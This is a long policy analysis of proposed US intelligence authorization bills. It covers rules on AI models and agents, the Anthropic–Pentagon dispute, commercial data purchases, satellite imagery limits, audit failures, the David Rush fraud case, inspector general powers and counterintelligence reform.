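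The House bill would make the analyst more likely to have a good model, but no provision described in the committee's public summary would change what the analyst had to do with the model's answer. Krishnamoorthi's measure might require the agency to tell someone about the practice, though its published description is too vague to be sure.

Under the Senate bill, the report would carry a label naming the model and its task. A planner could then call the contact and ask, for instance, whether the model handles the local dialect well. The DNI would have to review the agency's workflow and tell Congress whether a person must check the model's answers. If this use of AI were new to the agency, it should also appear in one of the advance reports, unless the agency started it between reports.

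The rules on agents would not apply to the analyst's question, because the definition excludes systems that only provide information for a person to act on. They would apply if the analyst let the model search the agency's databases and open files by itself. Even then, the agency could keep using the model this way, because the temporary ban covers only outside departments.

As far as the public can tell, neither bill would require a second analyst to confirm the man's identity or set a minimum accuracy for the model. The Senate bill would let more people see the model's role, but the protection would depend on whether they had the time and inclination to ask questions.

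### Who should set the limits

AI companies can also try to set limits through their contracts. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

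The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

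The government reasonably argues that a commander cannot safely plan an operation around a model that its developer might change or withdraw, and that nobody elected Anthropic's executives to decide how the country fights. Contract terms also give the public little protection. They cover only one company's models, so an agency can avoid them by buying from a competitor, and a company can hardly see what happens on a classified network. After the ruling, other suppliers have a reason not to ask for similar terms.

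Agencies understand their own work better than any supplier does, but an agency that sets its own limits can exempt itself from them. The remaining option is for Congress to set the limits, which would apply to every model from every company and remain in force when a new DNI took office. The dispute therefore strengthens the case for legislation, even for people who think the government was right to refuse Anthropic's terms.

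Neither intelligence committee has publicly proposed to restrict the two uses that Anthropic raised, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance with AI. The Senate bill's AI sections don't ban either use, and the House committee's summary lists no such ban. This may be partly because weapons are mainly a matter for the armed services committees. But surveillance is much closer to the intelligence committees' own work, particularly since agencies can buy data on Americans and use AI to search it.

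One clause in the Senate bill touches on the dispute: it would bar the NSA from excluding companies from its threat-sharing trial because of their or their employees' political or ideological views. However, only companies that supply AI to the IC or the Pentagon could take part, so a company that had lost all of that business would still be ineligible.

### Whether the rules would slow urgent work

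Supporters of faster adoption can reply that special rules for AI mostly add paperwork, because the agencies already have to obey the law whatever software they use. The fiscal year 2026 act, like H.R. 9624 as introduced, states that authorizing money does not make an unlawful activity lawful. The law of war protects civilians whether the target came from a person or a model.

This argument is right about what the agencies may do, but it doesn't address how anyone would discover that they had done something wrong. A general ban on unlawful attacks does not require anyone to record that a model supplied the target's name. Without that record, investigators of a mistaken strike could miss the cause, and the agency might keep using the model in the same way.

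The complaint about paperwork is stronger. The DNI would have to complete two reviews, a labeling policy and the first report on new uses, all within 90 days. The Senate bill would authorize $568 million in public funds for the DNI's Management Account, about 16% less than the $678.9 million in the fiscal year 2026 act. Both also allow additional classified amounts, and the Senate bill would close or move several of the DNI's units, so the office might be less stretched than it appears from these figures. The Senate committee itself accepts that reporting requirements accumulate, since another section of its bill would repeal requirements it calls "unnecessary, outdated, or duplicative".

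Most of Kelly's measures would do little to delay an operation. Software could add the labels automatically. Agencies could keep working during the targeting review and would not have to wait for Congress to respond to a report on new uses.

Section 703 temporarily bans outside agents but does not define "external department or agency". If the phrase includes the parts of the Defense Department outside the IC, a military command might have to wait a year or more before its agents could use intelligence, even during a war. Congress could fix this fairly easily by copying the waiver in Section 711, which lets an agency head act first and tell Congress within seven days.

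Some members have the opposite worry, that reporting to Congress is too weak a check. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who voted against the Senate bill, called it "a dramatic retreat" from oversight. He had filed two amendments about classified activities five days before the markup, but the majority refused to consider them, saying they had missed the committee's deadline. Wyden did not say whether the activities involved AI, but the episode shows that senators can learn of something that troubles them and still not get a vote on it.

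The public would learn even less. The reports on new uses would be classified, and the labels would appear only on the agencies' own systems. The report on targeting would have to be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, but Section 702 does not require anyone to publish it.

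## Open-source intelligence and purchased data

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence that analysts produce from material anyone can lawfully obtain, such as news reports, company records and social media posts. Agencies buy some of this material, including ship-tracking feeds, satellite images and, most controversially, records of where people's phones have been. Officials call purchased material commercially available information (CAI).

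The House Intelligence Committee wants the agencies to use more open-source intelligence (OSINT) but thinks they buy and share it badly. When it approved its fiscal year 2026 bill, H.R. 5167, the committee promised to support OSINT "while eliminating duplicative purchases" (House Intelligence Committee, 2025). This year the committee again wants less duplication and better sharing, and it wants Congress to have "greater visibility" into what the agencies spend.

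Agencies could end up buying the same data more than once. For example, intelligence officers in the Navy, the Coast Guard and the Treasury might all want to follow tankers carrying sanctioned oil. Each office could sign its own contract with the same data company, while an analyst at a fourth agency might not know that the government had the data at all. Congress could easily miss the duplication because the cost would be spread over several programs. According to the committee's report on H.R. 5167, that bill would have created a separate line for open-source spending in the National Intelligence Program's budget documents, which suggests that there wasn't one.

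The committee has not published the number or cost of duplicate contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether the waste is large. The evidence that the agencies have been slow to reform is stronger. H.R. 5167 would have withheld 2% of the DNI's Management Account, or about $13.5 million of the $674.5 million in public funding in that bill, until the DNI delivered an open-source plan and several updates that a December 2023 law had required. The committee probably had not received the plan when it proposed this.

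### What the House bill would do

The DNI would have to give Congress specific figures for the agencies' investment in OSINT and the number of civilian and military staff who work on it, both by program and across the IC. The bill would count staff as full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on OSINT would count as one. This is sensible, since many analysts use open sources for only part of their work. But the agencies would need a common rule about what to count. For example, an analyst who reads foreign newspapers for an hour each morning is arguably doing OSINT, but some agencies might not count that hour.

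The bill would also have the agencies look at "services of common concern", in which one agency does a job for the others. For example, one agency could buy the tanker data under a license that covers all of them, or run a single translation service for foreign broadcasts. The committee describes this part as an evaluation, so the agencies could study shared services and then keep buying separately.

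Another evaluation would cover how AI could fit into the management of open-source collection, according to Federal News Network. Collection managers decide which questions the agencies should try to answer and which sources to use. If a port's website already lists the ships at its docks, there may be no need to point a satellite at them. AI could help by checking each request against public material in many languages before anyone assigned a more expensive source. The committee's own description, however, mentions evaluating AI and bringing OSINT into collection management, which could be two separate measures.

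The remaining items are broad aims to improve how agencies share OSINT and to strengthen workforce development. The committee's summary includes no deadlines for any of this.

### How the measures compare with last year's

H.R. 5167 devoted an eleven-section title to OSINT reforms, some with detailed requirements, but Congress left them out of last year's final law. This year's bill repeats several of the reforms, though its public descriptions are much vaguer.

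| Subject | H.R. 5167 (fiscal year 2026) | H.R. 9624, as publicly described |
|---|---|---|
| Budget figures | Spending by program for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, compared with the year before | Specific figures on OSINT investment |
| Staff counts | Full-time equivalents, by program and across the IC | The same, in nearly the same words |
| Coordination | Officials responsible for six areas, including training and data sharing | Better sharing and an evaluation of common services |
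| Training | One required course for everyone who collects public or purchased data | "Workforce development" |
| Purchases of data | One official to oversee them across the IC | No such official mentioned |
| Financial checks | Annual audits, and quarterly briefings for two years | More reporting, with no mention of audits or quarterly briefings |
| Data on Americans | Agencies must purge what they collect incidentally | No purge mentioned |
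| AI | No separate evaluation in the OSINT title | An evaluation of AI for open-source work |

The budget figures and staff counts clearly remain, but the training requirement appears weaker. H.R. 5167 would have given the DNI's designated official a year to set up the course, existing staff another 180 days to complete it, and new staff 90 days from starting work. "Workforce development" could mean that course or only a few optional classes.

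It is harder to tell whether the committee has dropped the single official for data purchases, which Breaking Defense's *House Intel Committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* (2025) highlighted in its subheading. The committee's summary is too brief to settle this, and "reporting requirements" could easily cover the audits and briefings. The purge rule's absence from the summary is stronger evidence of a change, because the committee gave that rule its own line in 2025, but the rule could still be in the bill.

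The public record does not show why the earlier reforms failed. The joint statement on the final law, which the Senate Intelligence Committee published, does not discuss them. The House committee had sent H.R. 5167 to the full House by unanimous consent, so the reforms probably met resistance later, either in talks with the Senate or from the agencies.

The negotiators could have kept a weaker version of the OSINT sections as instructions in the joint statement. They did this with a section of H.R. 5167 that required Energy Department staff to report travel to countries such as China and Russia, and the statement instructs the department to do much the same. The statement has no similar instruction on OSINT, though the classified annex might. It does tell the executive branch to follow all direction in the House committee's report, but the report mostly just summarizes the OSINT sections,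 so this probably didn't restore them.

One plausible reason the reforms failed is the amount of work they required. If all 18 agencies had briefed Congress every quarter on their data purchases, they would have given 72 briefings a year, on top of the audits. The same committee was then taking credit for cutting unnecessary reports. If objections to the workload defeated the reforms, a bill that mainly requires budget figures and evaluations has a better chance, but it would also change less.

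### Buying data without a warrant

Privacy advocates worry more that agencies buy some of this data at all than that they buy the same data twice. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company. But many phone apps also record location, and companies called data brokers sell the records. An agency that buys them can learn much the same things about a person's movements without a warrant. It also gets data on everyone else who used the app, most of whom are not suspected of anything.

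An advisory panel to the DNI agreed with much of the factual basis for this objection. In a report that ODNI released in June 2023, the panel found that purchased data included sensitive information about nearly everyone, of a kind that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person. It also recommended that agencies catalog the data they were buying.

AI makes the problem worse because the size of these datasets used to give people some protection. A broker's location file may have billions of entries and no names. Finding out which people had attended a protest and then visited a particular lawyer would have meant writing a search, matching the phones to home addresses and checking the results by hand. An AI model connected to the right databases could do most of this from a question in plain English. H.R. 9624 would both encourage agencies to make more use of purchased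 data and increase their funding for frontier models.

The agencies reply that anyone can buy this data, including foreign governments, and that a purchase does not force a company to hand anything over. In a memo to Senator Wyden that became public in January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. It also said that it kept location data from phones in the United States in a separate database and had given staff permission to search that database five times in two and a half years.

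It would be odd to stop an American agency from buying ship positions that any shipping company can buy. The argument that agencies should be able to buy what others can is weaker for personal data, because a government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people or put them on a watchlist. The argument also doesn't apply to everything that lawmakers call commercially available. H.R. 5167's definition included information "intended for exclusive government use", as long as a private company provided it knowingly and voluntarily. A location database sold only to spy agencies would therefore have counted as commercially available information, and intelligence based on it as open-source, even though the public couldn't buy it.

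The main published rules on CAI are in a framework Haines issued in May 2024. Before buying sensitive data on Americans, an agency is supposed to weigh the data's value against the risk to privacy. It then has to add safeguards, such as limits on who can search the data. Agencies also follow procedures for Americans' information, which the attorney general approves under Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that governs much of their work. Neither the framework nor the procedures require a warrant for a purchase, and a later DNI can rewrite the framework.

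### Whether the House bill limits purchases

The public descriptions of H.R. 9624 mention no provision that would bar an agency from buying a particular kind of data or require it to ask a court first. The bill would require total spending and staff numbers to be reported to Congress.

In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a real limit on data purchases. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it.

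Last year's OSINT reforms did not go nearly that far either. H.R. 5167 had one direct restriction on buying data, meant to save money. It would have barred Defense Department intelligence offices from buying data they could already get from another such office, unless a senior official made an exception and told Congress within 30 days.

The purge rule was the main privacy measure in H.R. 5167, but it was badly drafted. It required agencies to delete public or purchased information about Americans that they collected "incidentally", but it didn't define that word or set a deadline. In surveillance law, incidental collection usually means picking up one person's information while targeting someone else. It is unclear whether that includes knowingly buying a file that covers millions of Americans. An agency could have argued that it bought the whole file on purpose and so had nothing to delete.

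The rule was also too broad if read literally. H.R. 5167 defined publicly available information to include anything published for the public, so an agency that saved a foreign newspaper article might have had to delete a passing reference to an American senator. The committee tried to narrow the rule by stating in its report that the rule would not limit authorities under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act or Executive Order 12333. But that exception does not appear in the section itself, and because the order covers so much intelligence work, the exception could have left the rule with little effect. A better rule, such as one that applied to sensitive data and set a date for deletion, would be worth having.

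Counting could still help a little, because Congress can't sensibly limit purchases it doesn't know about. But the House bill seems to count the wrong things for this purpose. Cost is a poor guide to how much a dataset reveals about people, since a small contract for location records could be far more intrusive than a large one for translated news. Congress would learn more from a list of the datasets that contain information on Americans, along with how often staff searched them and why. According to Bill Sponsor, a legislative tracking site, the Senate's bill for fiscal year 2026 had a section titled "Report on sensitive commercially available information". That title at least suggests a report about the data and not just its price.

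Better sharing could also hurt privacy. If one agency buys a dataset for everyone, the government saves money and has fewer copies to protect, but many more people may be able to search it, including people in offices that could not have justified buying it themselves. The shared services in the House bill would therefore need rules on who can search for Americans and for what purpose, but the committee's summary does not mention any.

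In their joint statement last year, the two intelligence committees said that agencies should, as far as practicable, avoid publicly available AI models found to contain information on Americans that the vendor had obtained unlawfully. This is advice rather than a ban, and it doesn't cover data that a broker collected and sold legally.

### Commercial satellite images

The committee has generally supported buying more images from private satellite companies. Industry and congressional sources told Breaking Defense that its 2026 bill, H.R. 5167, would have restored money the White House had cut from such purchases by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the country's spy satellites. The bill would also have let the NRO's director buy images for any national security, homeland defense or civilian use the director thought appropriate, without waiting for agencies to state their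 needs through a formal process that the committee's report called static.

This year's bill has a measure on "directing commercial remote sensing requirements" to better serve the intelligence agencies and the military. The measure could set clearer priorities for what the government buys or give one office more control over the requirements, but the public description is too short to determine which.

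The more contentious measure would "enforce restrictions" on companies under government contract that release sensitive images to the public. Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* (EO stands for Earth observation) describes it as a way to control what satellite operators can share. The committee's wording is narrower, covering only contractors, but this may make little difference in practice. In 2022 the NRO gave its main imagery contracts to BlackSky, Planet and Maxar (now Vantor), all of which regularly supply pictures to the press.

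There is a fair case for some restriction, because a picture of an American warship taken an hour ago could help Iran or a militia find it. Hiding the picture from China and Russia would achieve less, since they have their own imaging satellites. The Commerce Department already licenses American imaging satellites and can, for national security reasons, limit what their operators collect or distribute. The phrase "enforce restrictions" may mean that the House bill would mainly use contracts to back up existing limits.

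The committee's summary does not define "sensitive" or specify who would decide what qualifies, how long a restriction could last, or whether a company could appeal. This is dangerous because a company that depended on government contracts would have good reason to withhold any picture that might count as sensitive, and reporters would often not know the picture existed.

Journalists and researchers have used commercial satellite images to check governments' claims. In April 2022 the *New York Times* used Maxar's images to show that bodies had been lying in the streets of Bucha, Ukraine, while Russian troops still held the town, which contradicted Russia's account. In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute used Planet's images to find more than 100 missile silos that China was building in a desert. The House bill probably wouldn't have blocked either discovery, since both exposed the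 conduct of rival governments. It would be more likely to block images of a building that an American strike had hit by mistake, because officials could call them sensitive even if they were mainly embarrassing.

A short delay would remove much of the military danger because ships and troops move, and the delayed pictures would still show destroyed buildings. Congress could let the government hold back recent pictures of American forces for a few days and require a written reason for anything longer. Without such a limit, journalists could use foreign satellite companies, but they would have to pay for new suppliers and trust images from companies that answer to other governments. The intelligence agencies would also lose information, since their open-source analysts read what outside researchers publish.

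## Checks on secret spending and misconduct

The House Intelligence Committee's demand for figures on open-source spending is part of a broader complaint that the agencies do not fully account for their money, even to the few members of Congress who can see secret budgets. A law reproduced in PolicyRisk's *War and National Defense* already requires the DNI to send Congress classified papers justifying each agency's request within five days of the President's budget. The committee says in the bill that a "significant" amount of money does not appear in those papers and has "insufficient financial reporting during the fiscal year", according to Federal News Network.

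The committee has not published the amount or named the agencies responsible. An agency might have left a program out of its papers, described a large program in a single line, or moved money during the year without telling anyone. Leaving out a program on purpose would be close to defying Congress, while the other two could just be bad bookkeeping.

Some people in the White House apparently have the same complaint. Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, set up a small team in early 2025 to examine the intelligence budgets, according to Raw Story's *CIA stonewalls the White House* (2026), relaying an NBC News report. One unnamed person told NBC that CIA staff often came to meetings without answers to the office's questions. The CIA called the allegations "demonstrably false and inaccurate". Vought has long criticized the spy agencies' freedom to spend, and nobody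 has published what the team found, so this is fairly weak evidence of misspending. If the account is right, the CIA has been slow to answer even the office that controls how it receives its money.

### The David Rush case

The committee's public summary cites the case of David Rush, a former senior CIA official, as one example of waste, fraud and abuse in the secret budgets. FBI agents arrested Rush on May 19, 2026, after a search of his Virginia home found more than 300 one-kilogram gold bars worth over $40 million, according to an FBI affidavit described in WNYC's *Former senior CIA officer took home gold bars and millions in cash*.

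Much of the story was only an allegation at first. On June 5 Rush faced a single count of theft of public money, based on what the defense called "time-card fraud", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-CIA Officer to Remain in Jail After Partially Sealed Hearing* (2026). A magistrate judge kept Rush in jail that day as a flight risk. In The Washington Post's *CIA officer accused of stealing gold* (2026), unnamed people familiar with the investigation claimed that Rush had invented a secret program to divert government money. That claim was still unproven when the committee cited the case on July 20.

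Eleven weeks later, on October 6, Rush pleaded guilty to a scheme that cost the government about $194 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Federal Employee Pleads Guilty to Defrauding the Federal Government* (2026). He had invented government authorities, including a special access program, a type of secret program that even people with top secret clearances cannot see without specific permission. He had also lied about his education and military experience to reach a senior post. Raw Story reports that most of the money went into Florida real estate and that Rush also admitted revealing a secret source's identity to a foreign official. He agreed to forfeit $194 million, according to CBS News' *Ex-CIA official found with gold bars admits to sprawling scheme* (2026). He faces up to 20 years in prison at his sentencing on January 28, 2027 (New Vision's *Ex-CIA official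 with gold, cash stash pleads guilty to fraud* (2026)).

A person familiar with the White House review told NBC that the case was "just the tip of the iceberg", but no public evidence shows that other officials did anything similar.

The case only partly supports the committee's complaint. Rush deceived the CIA itself. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, says an internal investigation found the possible crimes and that the CIA immediately referred them to the FBI. No public evidence suggests that the CIA's leaders knew about the false program and hid it from Congress, so a ban on concealing financial information from the intelligence committees probably would not have stopped Rush.

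The case is better evidence that secrecy can keep colleagues from asking obvious questions. It also shows how easily a large theft can go unnoticed in the intelligence budget, since $194 million is about 0.24% of one year's request for the National Intelligence Program.

### Full costs, better systems and clean audits

The committee's first remedy is the ban on concealing financial information from the intelligence committees. The committee's summary does not define concealment or mention a penalty. An agency that deliberately kept a program off its books would clearly break such a rule, but one that sent Congress a vague description might argue that it had hidden nothing.

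Agency leaders would also have to make sure that Congress receives the "full, complete, and accurate cost" of every program, project and activity in the NIP. Someone could then compare an agency's total spending with the combined cost of its real programs and ask about any difference. This might have exposed Rush, but not if the stolen money had come out of a real program's budget under a believable label. The committee's summary also mentions separate measures on how the FBI accounts for its counterterrorism and counterintelligence work.

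The requirement's quoted wording also does not cover the military's separate intelligence budget. That budget made up $33.6 billion, or 29%, of the $115.5 billion the agencies requested for fiscal year 2026. The NIP accounted for the other $81.9 billion.

Agencies would also have to modernize the business systems they use to track funding decisions. The other remedies depend on these systems, because if an agency keeps its contracts in one database and its payments in another, its staff may not know what a program costs. New systems are expensive and often late, and the public descriptions of the bill give no deadline or budget for them.

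The last remedy concerns the audited financial statements that intelligence agencies have had to produce every year since 2014. According to the bill, only one agency has ever received a "clean" audit, in which the auditor concludes that the statements are fair and complete in all important respects. That agency is probably the National Reconnaissance Office, which has announced clean audits in the past.

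That record is poor, but one in 18 makes it look worse than it is, because the law covers only six organizations: ODNI, the CIA, the NSA, the NRO, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The other 12 are mostly small parts of larger departments, which have their own audits. But the law required the six to take all reasonable steps toward a clean audit by fiscal year 2016, so most are a decade late.

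They have some excuse, because an informant may refuse to sign a receipt, and an agency may rent an office through a company that hides its involvement. A 1949 law lets the CIA's director account for some confidential spending with only a signed certificate. The NRO's spending is easier to document, since it mainly buys and runs satellites and can get ordinary invoices from large companies. Still, much of what the other five spend goes on salaries, buildings and computers, which are no harder to count at a spy agency than anywhere else.

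The committee says it would "enforce accountability" for agencies without a clean audit but does not say how. Last year's House bill was softer on one of them, pushing the Defense Intelligence Agency to get a clean audit by the end of fiscal year 2026, according to the committee. The committee could withhold some money until an agency passes, as it tried last year over the overdue open-source plan. The threat might not be very credible, because members who want more intelligence on China will hesitate to cut the budget of an agency that collects it.

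A clean audit would also not rule out fraud, because auditors check samples of transactions and a forger can supply paperwork. Auditors do count valuable property, and one who asked to see the CIA's gold might well have noticed that nearly 300 bars were missing. But Rush could have blocked even that check if his false program gave him a reason to refuse auditors access.

### Law enforcement powers for the inspector general

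Christopher Fox, the Intelligence Community Inspector General (IC IG), can investigate wrongdoing but has no agents with police powers. Crawford and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced a separate bill to change this on June 9, 2026. The House Intelligence Committee then included the same change in H.R. 9624.

Many other inspectors general already have these powers. Federal law lets the Attorney General authorize them and their agents to carry firearms and make arrests without a warrant. They may also seek and execute warrants, which the Congressional Research Service's *Offices of Inspectors General and Law Enforcement Authority* counts as part of law enforcement authority. Normally the Attorney General must first find that the office is hampered without the powers, that help from other agencies is not enough, and that the office has internal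 safeguards (PolicyRisk's *Government Organization and Employees*). Congress has exempted 25 offices from needing that finding, including those at the Justice Department, NASA and the Railroad Retirement Board.

Crawford's separate bill, the House of Representatives' *Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act of 2026* (2026), would apply that section of the code to the IC IG and add the office to the exempt list. H.R. 9624 probably has similar wording, since Federal News Network describes the powers it would grant as the same ones cabinet-level inspectors general have.

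Crawford argues that secrecy can give wrongdoers "a false sense of security", and Grassley says that inspectors general should not have to work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Their main evidence comes from the House Intelligence Committee (2026), which says that the Justice Department declines to investigate more than 75% of the cases the IC IG refers to it, largely because classification makes it hard to build a complete case. That explanation is plausible, but some of the cases may have been weak. The committee also does not give the rate for other inspectors general, so it is unclear how unusual 75% is.

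Fox's examples are more persuasive. In a statement for a closed hearing on June 24, Fox (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, described three investigations that had dragged on for years:

- An intelligence employee bought illegal firearm parts from a Chinese company. The office waited 19 months for the Justice Department to decline the case, and the employee kept a job and a security clearance in the meantime.
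- A contractor looked up 159 people's security files without permission. The files included foreign contacts and other details that would help a foreign service choose whom to recruit. The office waited 16 months for the FBI before it could interview the contractor, who kept working for another 15 months after that.
- A former senior official joined a large contractor and contacted serving employees to influence contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Investigators opened the case in March 2021 and first interviewed the former official in December 2024.

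The new powers would help with some of this. Trained criminal investigators could get a warrant, secure evidence early, and write up a case in the form prosecutors need. But prosecutors would still decide whether to bring charges, and the IC IG would still sometimes have to wait for the FBI.

The powers may also be narrower than Fox suggests. Fox blames part of the delay in the contracting case on being "unable to compel testimony" and says the Parity Act would fix this. The act's text covers only firearms, arrests and warrants, so it would not add that power. Prosecutors could compel testimony through a grand jury, but that would again depend on the Justice Department. H.R. 9624 could go further than the Parity Act, though its public descriptions don't mention a power to compel testimony.

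The act also does little about Fox's biggest complaint, that agencies "delay, deter, deny" when investigators ask for records. Federal law already gives the IC IG direct access to the information it needs. In January 2026, Fox had 14 days to judge whether a whistleblower's complaint was urgent and credible, and asked another agency's inspector general about related reviews. That office said it knew of no "responsive documents", although its own review was eight days old. Fox would not have received a more honest answer by having police powers. A deadline for handing over records, with a report to Congress each time an agency missed it, would probably help more.

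More staff might help too. In its most recent six-month reporting period, Fox's office received 1,177 new hotline contacts and completed 11 investigations. It recovered $58,757, a small sum for an office meant to watch the spending of the whole IC.

### Whether the inspector general is independent enough

Neither the agencies nor civil liberties groups seem to have publicly opposed the new powers. The main doubts are about Fox, the inspector general who would hold them. Fox was a senior adviser to Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, before taking the post in October 2025, according to ODNI's *Inspector General*. In February 2026, Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general of the Interior Department, said in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter* that the appointment would give Congress and the public reason to question the work of the IC IG's office. He also criticized Gabbard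 for placing another top adviser there two weeks after a whistleblower reportedly first contacted the office's hotline.

Greenblatt was among the inspectors general whom President Trump dismissed in January 2025, and wrote this before Crawford introduced the Parity Act. Greenblatt also admitted to not knowing the facts of the whistleblower matter, but the concern about Fox's background does not depend on them. That concern matters more if the office gains the power to search homes and arrest people. An inspector general loyal to the administration could use those powers to hunt for officials who had embarrassed it, and could also ignore misconduct by its allies.

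Fox's statement partly supports both sides. Fox argues strongly for protecting whistleblowers and criticizes officials who obstruct oversight under the present administration. However, the statement's longest example is about another agency investigating employees of ODNI, where Fox had worked as an adviser. Fox also blames "a passive culture among inspectors general" for gaps that led to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting operation.

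Supporters can fairly reply that a judge must approve a search warrant and that prosecutors, not the inspector general, bring charges. Congress would also be giving the powers to the office, not to Fox personally, and Gabbard is no longer DNI. It would be strange to let investigators at the Railroad Retirement Board make arrests but not those who oversee the spy agencies. These points are a good answer to the fear of reckless searches, but a weaker one to the fear that the office will leave the administration's friends alone, because no judge can order an inspector general to open an investigation.

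The wider protections for inspectors general are also getting weaker. President Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general, according to Newhouse's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2026). In September 2026 the House Oversight Committee advanced a bill to abolish the council that oversees them and give that role to the White House (American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026)). The bill's supporters point to a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the council often missed requirements when it investigated inspectors general (Newhouse's *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (2026)). That is a real failing, but giving the White House the role would make inspectors general more dependent on the administration.

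The intelligence committees could reduce the risk by requiring Fox's office to report to them every search, every arrest, and each serious complaint it decided not to pursue. The public descriptions of H.R. 9624 do not mention such a rule.

### Bets on secret operations

A prediction market lets people bet on future events, such as whether a leader will lose power by a certain date. Someone who knows about a secret operation can profit by betting on it. In 2026 prosecutors charged a US soldier with using classified information to bet on the timing of the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. The soldier allegedly made more than $400,000 on Polymarket, according to Federal News Network.

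A sudden run of large bets on a raid could warn the target, because the odds are public. This is arguably a bigger problem than the money.

The House bill's ban on such trades exempts authorized intelligence activities. That exemption is sensible in some cases, such as when an officer needs to place small bets to investigate a foreign service that is doing the same. But because the ban also covers market manipulation, the exemption could allow an agency to deliberately shift the odds and mislead everyone who reads them as a forecast. The public descriptions of the bill do not specify who would have to approve that.

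The ban might not cover a case like the soldier's, because it applies to officers, employees and contractors of the IC, and most soldiers work for commands outside it. Prosecutors evidently think existing law already forbids this kind of betting, since they charged the soldier. The new rule would mainly make it easier for an agency to discipline its staff without a criminal trial. The quoted wording does not clearly cover an employee who tips off a friend, and the rule would be more useful if it did.

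The Senate's bill also has a ban, which covers intelligence employees and contractors with security clearances, according to *Gillibrand Announces Wins In The Committee-Passed FY2027 Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office. Because both committees favor a ban, some version has a good chance of surviving negotiations.

### Whether these checks would reach AI contracts

The committee wants to give the agencies significantly more money for frontier models, but it also complains that it cannot track how they spend the money they already have. The public descriptions of its financial checks don't mention AI contracts, though the checks are general enough to cover many of them.

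Suppose the NSA pays an AI company $30 million a year for a model that helps analysts translate intercepted calls. If the money came from the NIP, the NSA would have to include it in the full cost of the program that used the model. Congress might still see only a $400 million translation program, with no separate figure for AI. The cost would be even harder to find if the NSA bought the model as part of a larger cloud computing contract. For open-source intelligence, the committee wants separate spending figures for each program, but the public descriptions mention none for AI, even though the committee has made AI the focus of the bill.

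An audit could check whether the NSA had a valid contract and had paid the right amount. It would not normally test whether the translations were good, so the NSA could pass the audit even if it had wasted the whole $30 million on a poor model.

The IC IG could investigate a bribe or a rigged competition for an AI contract. The office already handles similar matters, as in Fox's case about the former official. Police powers would make such cases easier to prosecute. To judge how an agency uses a model, the office would need access to the system. Fox has asked for explicit power to inspect all systems, with no exceptions for "novel technologies", but the Parity Act does not include it.

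The public would probably not see the results, because even complete and accurate prices for every AI contract would almost certainly stay classified.

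## Counterintelligence, foreign ties and election threats

Counterintelligence means detecting foreign spies and stopping foreign governments' covert influence. The FBI leads it inside the United States, the CIA leads it abroad, and the armed services protect their own people and bases. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), part of ODNI, writes a common strategy but has little power to make the others follow it.

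The House Intelligence Committee thinks this arrangement is failing. On July 20 it complained of "failures of the U.S. counterintelligence posture" and called for the agencies to proactively disrupt foreign spying in the United States. Suppose the FBI is watching an engineer in Ohio who has hidden ties to Chinese intelligence, the Air Force has a report that the engineer has befriended a pilot, and the CIA knows which Chinese officer the engineer meets on trips abroad. Each agency might reasonably decide that its own information isn't worth acting on.

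The committee has not published any cases to support its complaint. The best public example is probably the loss of the CIA's informants in China, many of whom the Chinese government killed or jailed between 2010 and 2012. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that American investigators still disagreed about whether a traitor or a breached communications system was to blame. It is not obvious that a different chain of command would have prevented the losses.

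### The proposed National Counterintelligence Center

Last year's House bill, H.R. 5167, would have created a National Counterintelligence Center within ODNI, with a Senate-confirmed director who would "lead and direct" all federal counterintelligence work. The director could have ordered any intelligence agency to carry out a counterintelligence operation, or forbidden it to start one without the director's agreement. The center could also have run its own operations, read every agency's counterintelligence files and placed a liaison inside each agency.

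The bill would have given the center a central database on foreign spies, a polygraph program and the job of setting standards for offensive counterintelligence, which means turning a foreign service's operation against it, for example by feeding false reports to one of its spies. The bill would also have widened the legal definition of counterintelligence to cover deterring, disrupting, investigating and exploiting foreign spying as well as protecting against it.

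These powers went well beyond those of the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress set up after the September 11 attacks. That center pools intelligence and plans strategy, but the House Intelligence Committee notes in its review of the 9/11 Commission's work that the center never took on the full operational role the commission wanted.

In the Ohio case, a counterintelligence director could have collected all three pieces and told one agency to act. But the same director could have delayed an FBI operation while officials in Washington discussed it. The FBI objected to the plan in a 2025 letter to Congress, arguing that it would give decisions to people who weren't involved in the operations. The FBI was protecting its own authority, but its objection is still good because the agents on a case usually know the most about it.

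The center would also have posed a risk to civil liberties. Its director would have reported to the DNI, a political appointee, and had power over domestic investigations. The center's duties included countering foreign influence operations, which often involve Americans' political speech. A director who wanted to please the White House could have pushed agencies to treat its critics as suspects.

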